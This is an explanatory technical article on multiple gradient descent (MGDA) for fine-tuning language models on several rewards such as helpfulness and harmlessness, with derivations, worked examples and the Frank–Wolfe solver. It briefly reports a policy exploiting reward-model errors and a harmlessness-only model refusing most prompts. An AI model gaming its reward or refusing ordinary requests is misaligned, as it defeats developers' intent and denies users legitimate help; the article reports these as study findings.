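# Multiple gradient descent for language models trained on several rewards

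## Several rewards, one model: what the method is for

Multiple gradient descent is a method for training one model on several objectives at once. At each step, it computes for each objective the small change to the model that would improve that objective fastest. It then combines these changes into a single update that improves all the objectives, if such an update exists. *Steepest descent methods for multicriteria optimization* (Fliege and Svaiter, 2000) extended steepest descent to several objectives without requiring the user to weight or rank them. *Multiple-gradient descent algorithm (MGDA) for multiobjective optimization* (Désidéri, 2012) showed how to compute the shared update. *Multi-Task Learning as Multi-Objective Optimization* (Sener and Koltun, 2018) made MGDA practical for deep neural networks. For language models, the usual test case has two objectives, helpfulness to users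 and harmlessness.

### The policy and its reward

A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or fragment of a word), given the text so far. Sampling one token after another produces a whole response, so the model defines a probability distribution over responses y to any prompt x. In reinforcement learning, a policy is a rule that picks actions with certain probabilities. Here the policy is the language model, written π_θ(y|x), where θ stands for its trainable parameters, often several billion numbers. Lambert (2026) points out in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that this setup only loosely resembles textbook reinforcement learning. A robot's action changes the situation it faces next, whereas a language model's prompt comes from a dataset, its full response usually counts as one action, and it receives a single score at the end.

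That score is the reward, r(x, y). Where a computer can check the answer, as in arithmetic, a short program computes the reward. For a quality such as helpfulness, developers train a reward model, a second language model that outputs one number. *Understanding Helpfulness and Harmless Tension in Reward Models* (Tanwar and Atanasova, 2026) describes the standard recipe. People compare two responses to the same prompt, and training lowers the quantity −log σ(r(x, y⁺) − r(x, y⁻)), where y⁺ is the response they preferred, y⁻ is the other one, and σ maps any number to between 0 and 1. The quantity is close to zero when the preferred response scores far above the other, and large when it scores below. Reinforcement learning then fine-tunes the policy to make high-scoring responses more likely.

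A reward model only approximates human judgement, and a policy that maximises the score without restraint may exploit the errors, as *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, warns. The policy can collapse onto a narrow set of high-scoring responses, in the description of *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026). Developers therefore charge the policy for moving away from a reference policy π_ref, usually the model as it stood before reinforcement learning began. The regularised objective, which training maximises, is

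J(θ) = E[ r(x, y) ] − β E[ KL( π_θ(·|x) ‖ π_ref(·|x) ) ]

Here E denotes an average, over prompts x from the training set and responses y from the policy. KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one distribution has moved from another. *RL-finetuning LLMs from on- and off-policy data with a single algorithm* (2025) writes it out as

KL( π_θ(·|x) ‖ π_ref(·|x) ) = E[ log( π_θ(y|x) / π_ref(y|x) ) ], with y drawn from π_θ.

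If the reference policy produces a response once in a thousand attempts and the current policy produces it once in ten, the logarithm of the probability ratio is log 100, or about 4.6, so the penalty subtracts 4.6β from the reward each time the response appears. A large β keeps the model close to its starting point, and a small one lets it move further away to increase reward.

### Two rewards that disagree

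The helpful-and-harmless case comes from the AI company Anthropic. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022) describes two sets of human comparisons. One came from people who asked the model for help, and the other from people who tried to provoke it into harmful answers. Reward models trained mainly on one set did much worse than chance on the other. A model that had learned nothing about harmlessness would order about half the pairs correctly, so these models must have ranked most pairs in the wrong order.

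*Safe RLHF* (2023) gives an example in which the ranking of two responses reverses between helpfulness and harmlessness. The prompt asks how to become a serial killer. One response refuses and mentions the legal risks, while the other gives a full, well-organized answer. The full answer should rank higher for helpfulness and the refusal for harmlessness.

Bai and colleagues found that one reward model could learn both helpfulness and harmlessness from a mixture of the two datasets, and that larger models (up to 52 billion parameters) did better on both at once. Tanwar and Atanasova got weaker results with 54 reward models trained from two families of much smaller language models, GPT-2 and SmolLM2. Of the test items that at least one single-purpose model scored correctly, the mixed models also scored correctly only about 57% on helpfulness tasks and 62% on harmlessness tasks. Model size may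 explain part of the disagreement between the two studies. Separate reward models avoid the problem at this stage, but the two goals then conflict when the policy is trained.

An experiment in *Gradient-Adaptive Policy Optimization* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) shows how large it can get there. The paper brought MGDA to reinforcement learning from human feedback. Before combining any rewards, Li, Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned Mistral-7B, a model with seven billion parameters, on one reward at a time.

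| Reward used in training | Mean helpfulness score | Mean harmlessness score | Harmless responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 2.33 | 1.78 | 69% |
| Helpfulness only | 9.52 | −11.77 | 39% |
| Harmlessness only | −7.21 | 13.05 | 99% |

The model trained only for harmlessness refused most prompts. The scores come from the same reward models used in training, so they show how well each run met its target but are weaker evidence of how people would judge the answers.

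### Adding the rewards with fixed weights

For each reward r_i, define a reward loss L_i(θ) = −E[ r_i(x, y) ], so that lowering the loss raises the reward. The common practice, called linear scalarisation, is to choose positive weights w_i that sum to one and minimise the weighted sum Σ w_i L_i. *Iterative Foundation Model Fine-Tuning on Multiple Rewards* (2025) sets up the problem this way, with weights known in advance. According to *MGDA-DECOUPLED* (Vári-Kakas, Park and Tagasovska, 2026), most alignment pipelines rely on a fixed sum of this kind. The weighted sum is appealing because it combines several rewards into one loss that ordinary training software can minimise. However, Sener and Koltun observe that finding good weights typically takes a search that uses a lot of compute, or a rule of thumb, and some trade-offs can be unreachable with any choice of weights.

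Even with sensible weights, one reward can fall while the other rises. Whether this happens depends on the gradients. The gradient g_i lists the slopes of L_i, one for each trainable parameter. An entry of 5 means that a tiny increase in that parameter raises the loss by about five times that increase. If training moves the parameters from θ to θ − ηv, where v is the update vector and η is a small learning rate, the loss L_i changes by approximately −η g_i·v. The inner product g_i·v is the sum of the products of matching entries in g_i and v. The loss falls when this inner product is positive.

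Now let v be g_j, the gradient of a different loss L_j. A gradient step on L_j changes L_i by about −η g_i·g_j, as *Recon* (2023) shows, so when the inner product is negative, reducing one loss increases the other. *Gradient Surgery for Multi-Task Learning* (Yu, Kumar and colleagues, 2020) defines two such gradients as conflicting.

A model with two parameters shows the effect. Let the helpfulness loss have gradient g_1 = (5, 0) and the harmlessness loss have gradient g_2 = (−2, 1). Their inner product is −10, so they conflict. Equal weights give v = (1.5, 0.5). A gradient step with learning rate η then lowers the helpfulness loss by 7.5η and raises the harmlessness loss by 2.5η, while the weighted sum, which is the training objective, falls.

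Weights of 0.3 and 0.7 give v = (0.1, 0.7) instead, and both losses fall by 0.5η. The vector −v is then a common descent direction, along which a small enough step lowers every loss. But helpfulness now improves at one fifteenth of its former rate. A developer could not have fixed these weights beforehand because the gradients change as the model changes. MGDA computes new weights at every step, and here it would choose 0.3 and 0.7.

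A weighted sum can still be appropriate when rewards conflict. If someone values helpfulness and harmlessness equally, a large gain in one is worth a small loss in the other. Yu and colleagues make a similar point about averaged gradients. They attribute the trouble to conflict combined with two other conditions. The gradients differ greatly in length, so one dominates the average, and the losses curve sharply, so the slopes poorly predict the effect of a full-sized step. The number of rewards on each side of a conflict also matters. Vári-Kakas and colleagues describe a case where four gradients for qualities such as helpfulness and coherence point in roughly the same direction and a harmlessness gradient opposes them. Equal weights then favor the majority and may override safety.

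Helpfulness and harmlessness also don't conflict at every step. *ORPG* (Fang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) measured the two gradients while training a four-billion-parameter model. On average, the gradients were compatible through most of the training, and the run that simply added them recorded no conflicts. With the full ORPG method, which also rebalances compatible gradients, conflicts appeared late, and the rule for resolving them applied in 6.5% of cases on average. The training prompts were general instructions, which probably produced less conflict between the two rewards than requests designed to provoke harm would have.

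### Pareto optimal and Pareto stationary

With several losses there is usually no single best model, so optimisation theory uses a weaker comparison called dominance. One model dominates another if it is at least as good on every loss and better on at least one. In the Mistral experiment, a model trained on both rewards with adjustable weights scored 6.93 for helpfulness and 6.08 for harmlessness, and on those scores it dominates the starting model. Neither single-reward model dominates the other.

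A model is Pareto optimal if no change to its parameters, however large, lowers one loss without raising another. With rewards for helpfulness and harmlessness, making such a model more helpful would make it less harmless, and vice versa. The Pareto front is the set of reward combinations that Pareto optimal models reach. On a chart of helpfulness against harmlessness, it lies on the outer edge of what is attainable.

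Gradients give only local information, so a training algorithm that relies on them can only aim for a local condition. A point is Pareto stationary if it has no common descent direction. With g_1 = (1, 0) and g_2 = (−2, 0), for instance, every move that lowers one loss to first order raises the other. Every Pareto optimal point is Pareto stationary, but a Pareto stationary point may not be Pareto optimal. If the harmlessness loss is flat at some point, then g_2 is zero and no direction lowers that loss to first order. The point is therefore stationary even if another model is better on both rewards.

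### One training step, and what it guarantees

A single step of MGDA on a language model begins with the current policy sampling responses to a batch of prompts. Every reward model scores every response, so each response gets, for example, a helpfulness score and a harmlessness score. From these responses and their scores, the training program estimates one gradient per reward, g_1, g_2 and so on. It then solves a small minimum-norm problem, which is to find non-negative weights λ_i, summing to one, that make v = Σ λ_i g_i as short as possible. The program uses the shortest vector because stepping against it makes the slowest-improving loss improve as fast as possible. Finally, it updates the parameters, θ ← θ − ηv, and starts again with fresh responses.

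MGDA differs from competing methods in when it merges the rewards, which is how Fang and colleagues sort the existing methods. Some methods add the rewards first. Others turn each reward into an advantage, a measure of how much better a response scored than a reference level such as its group's average, and then add the advantages. Both kinds produce a single gradient, which doesn't show whether helpfulness and harmlessness called for conflicting updates. MGDA computes a gradient for each reward before combining them, so it can respond to the angle between them. The KL penalty doesn't need separate gradients because there is only one policy and one reference. In ORPG, Fang and colleagues account for the penalty once, after combining the reward gradients, so a guarantee about v covers only the reward losses, and the penalty can still change the direction of the final step.

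Désidéri showed that if the shortest vector is zero, the model is already at a Pareto stationary point, and otherwise a small enough step against that vector lowers every loss. This guarantee assumes exact gradients, but training on sampled text provides only estimates. *Mitigating Gradient Bias in Multi-objective Learning* (2022) describes the algorithm as improving all objectives together until it reaches a Pareto stationary point, where it stops. Training on a weighted sum of the rewards would often continue from the same point, giving up some of one reward for more of another.

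MGDA guarantees local improvement of every loss, but no particular final trade-off. It calculates the weights λ_i from the lengths and angles of the gradients, without accounting for how much helpfulness a developer would sacrifice for a given gain in harmlessness. Two runs from different starting models may end at quite different balances. *Reward-free Alignment for Conflicting Objectives* (2026) objects that MGDA may settle at arbitrary stationary points, unrelated to the trade-off that the user specified. Li and colleagues, who build on MGDA, list the same problem among its disadvantages for language models. The problem is minor for a developer who wants neither reward to suffer and has no firm view of how much of one to give up for the other. A developer who wants a specific balance has to add that information to the update by other means.

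## Steepest descent for several losses at once

With one loss, steepest descent moves the parameters along −g, the direction in which that loss falls fastest. With several losses, this direction can differ for each loss, but a single update has to reduce them all. Fliege and Svaiter defined the shared direction through a small optimisation problem, whose solution is the vector −v that MGDA steps along. Solving the problem by hand shows where the weights λ_i come from, why they sum to one, and how much each loss improves.

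### One problem for all the losses

Let d be a proposed change to the parameters. To first order, it changes a single loss by g·d. Ordinary steepest descent picks the d that minimises

g·d + ½‖d‖²

where ‖d‖ is the length of d. The second term is there because the first has no minimum on its own: doubling any downhill step doubles the predicted fall in the loss. The squared length grows faster than the predicted fall, so it limits the step. Setting the derivative, g + d, to zero gives d = −g.

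For several losses, Fliege and Svaiter put the largest of the changes, max_i g_i·d, in place of g·d. If the largest change is negative, every loss falls. A maximum has kinks where it has no derivative, so the problem is easier to handle with one extra number, α:

minimise α + ½‖d‖² over d and α, subject to g_i·d ≤ α for every i

The constraints make α an upper limit on the first-order change in any loss, and minimising α lowers it to the largest of these changes. If α = −0.3 at the solution, for example, a step of d lowers every loss by at least 0.3, to first order. The term ½‖d‖² limits the size of the step, as before.

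The problem involves a value judgement even though it has no weights. Apart from the length of the step, only the loss that improves least affects the objective, so a large gain in helpfulness cannot make up for a small gain in harmlessness.

Setting d = 0 and α = 0 satisfies every constraint and gives a value of zero, so the minimum is never positive. *Complexity of gradient descent for multiobjective optimization* (Fliege, Vaz and Vicente, 2018) includes a short proof that the minimum is negative unless the point is Pareto stationary. If the point is not Pareto stationary, there is a common descent direction u, and every product g_i·u is negative. A small multiple tu lowers the losses in proportion to t, while ½‖tu‖² grows only with t², so the total is negative for small t. When the minimum is negative, α must be negative too, so the solution d is a common descent direction.

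### Deriving the weights

The unknown d has one entry per trainable parameter, so searching for it directly would involve billions of numbers. The problem has a dual, a second problem with one unknown per constraint, here one per reward. Chen, Tang and Yang (2022) give the full derivation in *A Barzilai-Borwein Descent Method for Multiobjective Optimization Problems*.

First, give each constraint a multiplier λ_i ≥ 0. The amount by which d breaks the constraint is g_i·d − α. Multiplying each amount by its λ_i and adding the results to the objective gives the Lagrangian:

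α + ½‖d‖² + Σ λ_i (g_i·d − α)

Collecting the terms in α turns this into

α (1 − Σ λ_i) + ½‖d‖² + d·Σ λ_i g_i

Next, hold the multipliers fixed and minimise over α and d. If the multipliers did not sum to one, α would have a non-zero coefficient, and sending α to plus or minus infinity would push the expression down without limit. A finite minimum therefore requires Σ λ_i = 1, and the terms in α cancel. The derivative with respect to d is d + Σ λ_i g_i, which is zero when

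d = −Σ λ_i g_i = −v

Substituting this back leaves ½‖v‖² − ‖v‖² = −½‖v‖².

For any non-negative multipliers that sum to one, −½‖v‖² is a lower bound on the minimum of the original problem. The dual problem, called the minimum-norm problem, is to choose the multipliers that make this bound as high as possible, which means making v as short as possible. Because the original problem is convex and its constraints are linear, strong duality holds, so the best lower bound equals the minimum. The training program can therefore search over a handful of multipliers, usually with the Frank–Wolfe algorithm, and compute d from them.

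The Karush–Kuhn–Tucker (KKT) conditions list everything that d, α and the multipliers must satisfy at the solution. Most of them have come up already: the constraints g_i·d ≤ α, the non-negative multipliers, their sum of one, and d = −Σ λ_i g_i. The remaining condition, complementary slackness, is

λ_i (g_i·d − α) = 0 for every i

A loss with positive weight therefore changes by exactly α, and any loss that falls faster than that has weight zero.

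The shortest v is unique, but more than one set of weights may produce it. For example, if two rewards have identical gradients, any split of their combined weight gives the same v. The individual weights are then a poor guide to which reward is driving the update.

### The nearest point to the origin

Désidéri arrived at the same vector through geometry. Each gradient can be drawn as an arrow from the origin. The weighted averages of the gradients, with non-negative weights that sum to one, form a region called the convex hull. For two gradients, the hull is the line segment between the tips of the arrows, and for three it is usually a triangle. The vector v runs from the origin to the nearest point of the hull.

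Fiorini, Duvigneau and Désidéri (2014), in *Optimization of an Unsteady System Governed by PDEs*, search for this point in two stages. With three gradients, the first stage drops a perpendicular from the origin onto the plane through their tips. If the perpendicular meets the plane inside the triangle formed by the tips, the meeting point is v, and all three gradients have positive weight. If it meets the plane outside the triangle, the point of the triangle nearest the origin lies on an edge or at a corner, so at least one gradient has weight zero.

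If v = 0, then Σ λ_i g_i = 0, so for any direction d the weighted average of the changes g_i·d is zero. An average of negative numbers cannot be zero, so no direction lowers every loss, and the point is Pareto stationary.

Now suppose that v is not zero. Désidéri's result is that

g_i·v ≥ ‖v‖² for every i

To prove it, start at v and move a fraction t of the way towards the tip of g_i. The new point, v + t(g_i − v), still lies in the hull, and its squared length is

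‖v‖² + 2t v·(g_i − v) + t²‖g_i − v‖²

If v·(g_i − v) were negative, the middle term would outweigh the last one for small t, and the new point would be closer to the origin than v. But v is the closest point, so v·(g_i − v) is at least zero, which rearranges to the inequality above. Every g_i·v is then positive, so −v is a common descent direction.

The inequality g_i·v ≥ ‖v‖² is an equality for each loss with positive weight, because the weighted average of the products g_i·v is Σ λ_i g_i·v = v·v = ‖v‖² and none of the products is smaller than that. To first order, the step θ ← θ − ηv therefore lowers each of these losses by the same amount, η‖v‖², and lowers each loss with weight zero by at least as much. This matches the Lagrangian derivation, with α = −‖v‖².

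The rates are equal in the rewards' own units, so an improvement of 0.1 may be large for a reward that runs from 0 to 1 and almost nothing for one that runs from −10 to 10. Rescaling the gradients can reduce this imbalance.

### Why the direction is the steepest

Attouch, Garrigos and Goudou (2014), in *A dynamic gradient approach to Pareto optimization with nonsmooth convex objective functions*, justify the name "steepest descent" by comparing directions of length one. For any such direction u, the largest of the changes g_i·u is at least their weighted average, v·u, and v·u is at least −‖v‖. So no direction can lower every loss at a rate above ‖v‖ per unit of distance. The direction −v/‖v‖ achieves that rate, because g_i·v ≥ ‖v‖² for every i. Attouch and colleagues also show that replacing the term ½‖d‖² with ‖d‖^r/r, for any r above 1, changes the length of the solution but not its direction.

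The idea is older than MGDA. Attouch and colleagues trace it to work by Henry, Cornet and Smale in the 1970s on allocating resources in an economy. Chen and colleagues credit Mukai (1980) with the first descent method for several objectives and say that Fliege and Svaiter reinvented it independently. In Désidéri's 2009 research report, *Multiple-Gradient Descent Algorithm (MGDA)*, the algorithm was the first, cooperative phase of an engineering design process. Once the objectives could no longer all be improved together, the engineers could either stop or begin a competitive phase based on game theory.

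A weighted sum of losses is a single number that should fall as training proceeds. MGDA has no such combined loss because, as Attouch and colleagues note, the steepest descent direction is not generally the gradient of any function. The length of v is a better measure of how much shared improvement remains. *Complexity Bounds for Smooth Multiobjective Optimization* (Sampaio, 2025) calls this length the Pareto stationarity gap.

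*Jacobian Descent for Multi-Objective Optimization* (2024) points out that a single loss with zero gradient brings the gap to zero, because the convex hull of the gradients then contains the origin. If the harmlessness reward has reached its maximum, a developer therefore has to drop it from the minimum-norm problem before MGDA can improve helpfulness further.

### A worked example

Suppose the helpfulness loss has gradient g_1 = (1, 0) and the harmlessness loss has gradient g_2 = (−2, 2). The gradients conflict because their inner product, −2, is negative. Their sum is (−1, 2), which has inner product −1 with g_1 and 6 with g_2. A step against the sum with learning rate η therefore raises the helpfulness loss by η and lowers the harmlessness loss by 6η, to first order.

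To find the MGDA update, write λ for the weight on g_1 and 1 − λ for the weight on g_2. Then

v = (3λ − 2, 2 − 2λ)

‖v‖² = 13λ² − 20λ + 8

The derivative, 26λ − 20, is zero at λ = 10/13, which leaves 3/13 for the other weight. The shortest vector is v = (4/13, 6/13), and the inner products are

g_1·v = 4/13

g_2·v = −8/13 + 12/13 = 4/13

‖v‖² = 16/169 + 36/169 = 4/13

Both losses fall by 4η/13, or about 0.31η. The solution of the Fliege–Svaiter problem is d = (−4/13, −6/13) with α = −4/13. The objective value there is −4/13 + 2/13 = −2/13, and the dual value, −½‖v‖², is also −2/13. Every dual value is a lower bound on the objective, so no other choice of d and α does better.

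The MGDA step improves both losses, but it lowers their total by only 0.62η, while a step against the sum of the gradients lowers it by 5η. Much of the gap is because v is short, with a length of 0.55 against 2.24 for the sum. But even if both steps had the same length, the step against the sum would lower the total about twice as much.

A third reward, such as one for concise answers, may leave v unchanged. If its gradient is (1, 2), its inner product with v is 16/13, which is already above ‖v‖². The new gradient therefore gets weight zero, and the third loss falls four times as fast as each of the other two. If the gradient is (0, −1) instead, the weights 0.4, 0.2 and 0.4 make the three gradients cancel exactly, so no common descent direction exists and MGDA stops. In general, adding a reward never shrinks the convex hull of the gradients, so it never makes v longer.

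The sign of the update is easy to get wrong. In *MORL-Prompt*, Jafari, Mekala and colleagues (2024) trained a small network to write prompts for a frozen language model, using three rewards on the model's output. They define d by the Fliege–Svaiter problem but print the update as θ ← θ − ηd. Since d is already a descent direction, subtracting it raises the losses, by 4η/13 each in the example above. Their pseudocode has the correct update, θ ← θ − η Σ λ_i g_i, so the error probably affects only the printed equations.

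### From a direction to a finite step

So far the guarantee covers only the first-order change in each loss. A step of finite size can still raise a loss that curves sharply. To rule this out, suppose that each gradient changes by at most C times the distance between any two parameter settings. Then

L_i(θ − ηv) ≤ L_i(θ) − η g_i·v + ½Cη²‖v‖²

Because g_i·v is at least ‖v‖², every loss falls by at least η(1 − ½Cη)‖v‖², which is positive for any learning rate below 2/C. In the worked example, if C = 10 and η = 0.1, both losses fall by at least 0.015, half the first-order prediction. *Multilingual Fine-Tuning via Localized Gradient Conflict Resolution* (2026) extends this argument to a method that solves a separate minimum-norm problem for each block of a model's parameters. The inner products from the blocks add up, so the combined step still lowers every loss.

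The constant C is unknown for a large language model. Fliege, Vaz and Vicente avoid needing it by using a line search, which starts from a full step and halves it until every loss has fallen by at least a set fraction of the predicted amount. This suits problems where the losses are quick to compute, but for a language model, each trial step would require generating new responses and scoring them with every reward model. *Auto-conditioned Gradient Descent Methods for Multiobjective Optimization* (Jiang, 2026) replaces the search with a running estimate of curvature. After each step, the method compares the actual change in each loss with the change predicted from its gradient, and it shortens later steps if the gap is larger than expected. The convergence rates are the same as with a line search, though some losses may rise during a limited number of early steps.

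### How fast the method converges

The bound for a single step leads directly to a convergence rate. With η = 1/C, every step lowers every loss by at least ‖v‖²/(2C). Suppose that one of the losses cannot fall by more than Δ in total. After k steps, the average of ‖v‖² is then at most 2CΔ/k, so at least one of those steps had

‖v‖ ≤ √(2CΔ/k)

Only one loss needs a lower bound for this to work. If a reward is between 0 and 1, its loss is never below −1, so Δ is at most 1. Halving the bound on ‖v‖ takes four times as many steps.

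Fliege and colleagues proved this rate, along with faster ones for convex and strongly convex losses. A loss is convex if its surface never dips below any of its tangent planes, and strongly convex if it also curves upwards everywhere by at least a fixed amount, μ. The table gives the rates with exact gradients, where ε is the target value of the quantity in the second column.

| Shape of the losses | Quantity that shrinks | Rate after k steps | Steps needed to reach ε |
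|---|---|---|---|
| Non-convex | Smallest ‖v‖ so far | 1/√k | Order of 1/ε² |
| Convex | Margin by which another model could beat this one on every loss | 1/k | Order of 1/ε |
| Strongly convex | Distance to a Pareto optimal point | r^k, with r below 1 | Order of log(1/ε) |

All three rates require gradients that change smoothly, as in the single-step bound. For the two convex rates, Fliege and colleagues also assumed that the parameters settle down to a limit. In the convex case they measured progress by a weighted gap between the current losses and the losses at that limit, using weights that the algorithm itself generates. Tanabe, Fukuda and Yamashita (2020), in *Convergence rates analysis of a multiobjective proximal gradient method*, object that such a measure cannot compare one method with another. They use the margin in the table instead:

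u(θ) = sup_θ′ min_i ( L_i(θ) − L_i(θ′) )

The inner minimum is the smallest advantage that an alternative model θ′ has over the current model on any loss. The supremum, written sup, is the largest value of this minimum over all alternatives. If u(θ) = 0.2, no alternative improves every loss by more than 0.2. If u(θ) = 0, the model is weakly Pareto optimal, meaning no alternative lowers every loss at once, though one may still lower some losses and leave the rest unchanged.

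Tanabe and colleagues proved the 1/k rate by assuming that good alternatives lie within a bounded distance of the starting point, rather than that the parameters converge. Their result covers a family of methods that includes steepest descent. An accelerated version improves the rate to 1/k², according to *Global o(1/k²) Merit Complexity of Regularized Newton Methods for Convex Multiobjective Optimization* (2026).

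In the strongly convex case, each step multiplies the distance to the limit by at most √(1 − μ/ℓ), where 1/ℓ is the learning rate. If μ/ℓ is 0.01, the factor is at most about 0.995, and the distance halves within about 138 steps. Tanabe and colleagues show that every Pareto stationary point is weakly Pareto optimal when the losses are convex, and Pareto optimal when they are strictly convex, as strongly convex losses always are.

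A language model's reward losses are not convex in its parameters, so only the first row of the table applies to it. That guarantee covers only the best step so far, which may not be the last one, and a small ‖v‖ may mark a stationary point that is far from Pareto optimal. Sampaio proved that, for non-convex losses, any method that uses only loss values and gradients needs on the order of 1/ε² steps in the worst case, so no such method can improve on the rate in that row in general.

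MGDA also doesn't reach stationary points faster than training on a fixed weighted sum. Because v is the shortest weighted average of the gradients, ‖v‖ is never larger than ‖Σ w_i g_i‖, the length of the weighted sum's gradient. When ordinary gradient descent drives that gradient towards zero, it therefore drives ‖v‖ towards zero as well, and its worst-case rate for non-convex losses is also 1/√k. For strongly convex losses, Sampaio finds that an accelerated method applied to a fixed weighted sum already achieves the best possible order of convergence. The advantage of MGDA is that no reward falls during training, provided the gradients are exact and the learning rate is small enough.

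## Finding the weights with the Frank–Wolfe algorithm

The minimum-norm problem has one unknown weight per reward, however many parameters the model has. Multiplying out the squared length of v shows what a solver needs to know about the gradients:

‖v‖² = Σ_i Σ_j λ_i λ_j (g_i·g_j) = λᵀMλ

Here M is the Gram matrix, whose entries are the inner products M_ij = g_i·g_j. *Wolfe's Minimum-Norm-Point Method Generalizes the Simplex Method* (Disser and Mosis, 2026) writes the problem in the same form. The gradients appear only through their inner products, so the training program reads the long vectors once to compute M and then works with a few numbers. M also gives the rate at which each loss falls, because g_i·v is the i-th entry of Mλ.

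M is symmetric, so with m rewards it has m(m+1)/2 different entries. Jafari and colleagues trained a 3.1-million-parameter network on three rewards, so they needed only six numbers to find the weights at each step. Vári-Kakas and colleagues fine-tuned models of up to 2.6 billion parameters on four objectives by direct preference optimisation, which trains on pairs of responses without a separate reward model. They found that M required negligible computation compared with the forward and backward passes that produce the gradients, although the amount grows with the square of the number of objectives.

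### A formula for two rewards

With two rewards, write λ for the weight on g_1 and 1 − λ for the weight on g_2. Then ‖v‖² is a quadratic function of λ, and its lowest point is at

λ = (M_22 − M_12) / (M_11 − 2M_12 + M_22)

Sener and Koltun clip the result to the range from 0 to 1, so 1.4 becomes 1 and −0.2 becomes 0. Clipping gives the exact answer because a parabola falls steadily towards its lowest point, so if that point is outside the range, the best permitted λ is the end of the range nearest to it. For the gradients (1, 0) and (−2, 2) in the worked example, M_11 = 1, M_12 = −2 and M_22 = 8, so the formula gives 10/13, as before.

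When the gradients conflict, M_12 is negative, so M_22 − M_12 and M_11 − M_12 are both positive. The denominator is their sum, so λ lies strictly between 0 and 1 and is never clipped. Clipping applies when M_12 is larger than the squared length of the shorter gradient. For example, if g_1 = (1, 0) and g_2 = (3, 1), the formula gives λ = 1.4, which is clipped to 1, so all the weight goes on g_1. A step against g_1 then lowers the first loss by η and the second by 3η. If the two gradients are identical, the denominator is zero, so the code has to check for this case.

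The formula is enough for a run with two rewards, such as the Mistral experiment of Li and colleagues, which used one reward for helpfulness and one for harmlessness. With three or more rewards, the weights are harder to find because nobody knows in advance which will be zero.

### The solver line by line

Sener and Koltun solve the general case with the Frank–Wolfe algorithm, which Marguerite Frank and Philip Wolfe published in 1956 as a method for quadratic programming. Their solver runs once per training step, as follows:

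1. Set every weight to 1/m.
2. Compute the Gram matrix M.
3. Compute g_i·v for every objective, and choose the objective s for which it is smallest.
4. Find the fraction γ, between 0 and 1, that makes (1 − γ)v + γg_s as short as possible.
5. Replace the weights λ by (1 − γ)λ + γe_s, where e_s puts all the weight on objective s.
6. Go back to line 3, unless γ is close to zero or the number of iterations has reached its limit.

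Line 3 picks the loss that the current direction helps least or harms most. Shifting weight to this loss also shortens v fastest initially, because moving a small fraction γ of the weight to objective i changes ‖v‖² by about 2γ(g_i·v − ‖v‖²), which is lowest when g_i·v is smallest.

Line 4 is an exact line search. It looks for the shortest vector on the segment between v and g_s, which is the two-gradient problem again, so the same formula solves it:

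γ = (‖v‖² − g_s·v) / ‖v − g_s‖²

The numerator is never negative, because ‖v‖² is a weighted average of the products g_i·v, and g_s·v is the smallest of them. The program therefore only has to cap γ at 1. The solver computes all the quantities from M and λ, so it doesn't need to use the gradients directly.

The update in line 5 keeps the weights non-negative and summing to one because it takes a weighted average of λ and e_s, which both meet these conditions. Ordinary gradient descent on the weights could make some of them negative or change their sum, so it would need a projection step to replace them with the nearest valid weights.

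### An example with three gradients

When the gradients are (1, 0) for helpfulness, (−2, 2) for harmlessness and (0, 1) for a third reward that favors concise answers, equal weights give v = (−1/3, 1). Its inner product with the helpfulness gradient is −1/3, so a step against v would make the model less helpful.

The solver therefore shifts weight to helpfulness. Since ‖v‖² = 10/9 and ‖v − g_1‖² = 25/9, the step size is γ = (10/9 + 1/3)/(25/9) = 0.52. Each weight shrinks from 1/3 to 0.16, then helpfulness gains 0.52, and v becomes (0.36, 0.48). All three inner products are now positive, so one iteration has produced a common descent direction.

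Harmlessness now improves least, so the next iteration moves towards its gradient. The step size γ is only about 0.015, and ‖v‖² falls from 0.36 to about 0.358. The table shows 20 iterations of the solver, with the exact solution for comparison.

| Iteration | Weights | g_1·v | g_2·v | g_3·v | ‖v‖² |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.33, 0.33, 0.33 | −0.333 | 2.667 | 1.000 | 1.111 |
| 1 | 0.68, 0.16, 0.16 | 0.360 | 0.240 | 0.480 | 0.360 |
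| 2 | 0.67, 0.17, 0.16 | 0.324 | 0.358 | 0.503 | 0.358 |
| 3 | 0.69, 0.16, 0.15 | 0.357 | 0.245 | 0.479 | 0.357 |
| 20 | 0.71, 0.19, 0.10 | 0.318 | 0.339 | 0.488 | 0.339 |
| Exact solution | 0.77, 0.23, 0 | 0.308 | 0.308 | 0.462 | 0.308 |

The exact solution gives conciseness no weight, because that loss already falls faster than the other two. But the solver can lower that weight only by adding weight to another objective, which multiplies the conciseness weight by 1 − γ, and γ is small. After 20 iterations, the limit Vári-Kakas and colleagues set in their own runs, the weight is still 0.10. Reducing it to 0.01 takes nearly 500 iterations.

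Lacoste-Julien and Jaggi (2015), in *On the Global Linear Convergence of Frank-Wolfe Optimization Variants*, call this pattern zig-zagging. The shortest vector lies on the edge of the triangle between g_1 and g_2, and the solver approaches that edge by stepping toward its two ends in turn. When the solution lies on the boundary of the convex hull, as it does here, the excess of ‖v‖² over its minimum shrinks only in proportion to 1/t after t iterations. Lacoste-Julien and Jaggi cite lower bounds from around 1970, by Canon and Cullum and by Wolfe, which show that the rate is essentially no better. If the solution lies strictly inside the hull, the excess shrinks by at least a constant factor per iteration.

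The starting weights matter too. If the solver started with all the weight on helpfulness, it would first move towards harmlessness, and the line search would land exactly on the solution. Conciseness would never receive any weight, so the solver would have none to remove.

### Knowing when to stop

In Li and colleagues, the proof that every reward improves relies on the KKT conditions, which hold only at the exact minimum. A solver that stops early needs another guarantee, and the Frank–Wolfe gap provides one:

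G = ‖v‖² − min_i g_i·v

The gap is the numerator of γ, so each iteration computes it anyway. It is zero at the exact solution. By definition, every inner product satisfies

g_i·v ≥ ‖v‖² − G

If G is below ‖v‖², the right-hand side is positive and, to first order, every loss falls. With equal weights in the example, G is 1.11 + 0.33 = 1.44, which is above ‖v‖² = 1.11. After one iteration, G is 0.36 − 0.24 = 0.12, well below ‖v‖² = 0.36, so the solver could stop. The test covers only the gradients used to compute M, and gradients estimated from sampled text contain errors.

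The ratio G/‖v‖² also bounds how far an approximate solution falls short of the best rate of improvement. A step against v lowers the slowest-improving loss at a rate of min_i g_i·v/‖v‖ per unit of distance. The best possible rate is the length of the exact solution, which is at most ‖v‖. The approximate direction therefore achieves at least a fraction 1 − G/‖v‖² of the best rate. For example, if G is a tenth of ‖v‖², the slowest-improving loss falls at no less than 90% of the best rate.

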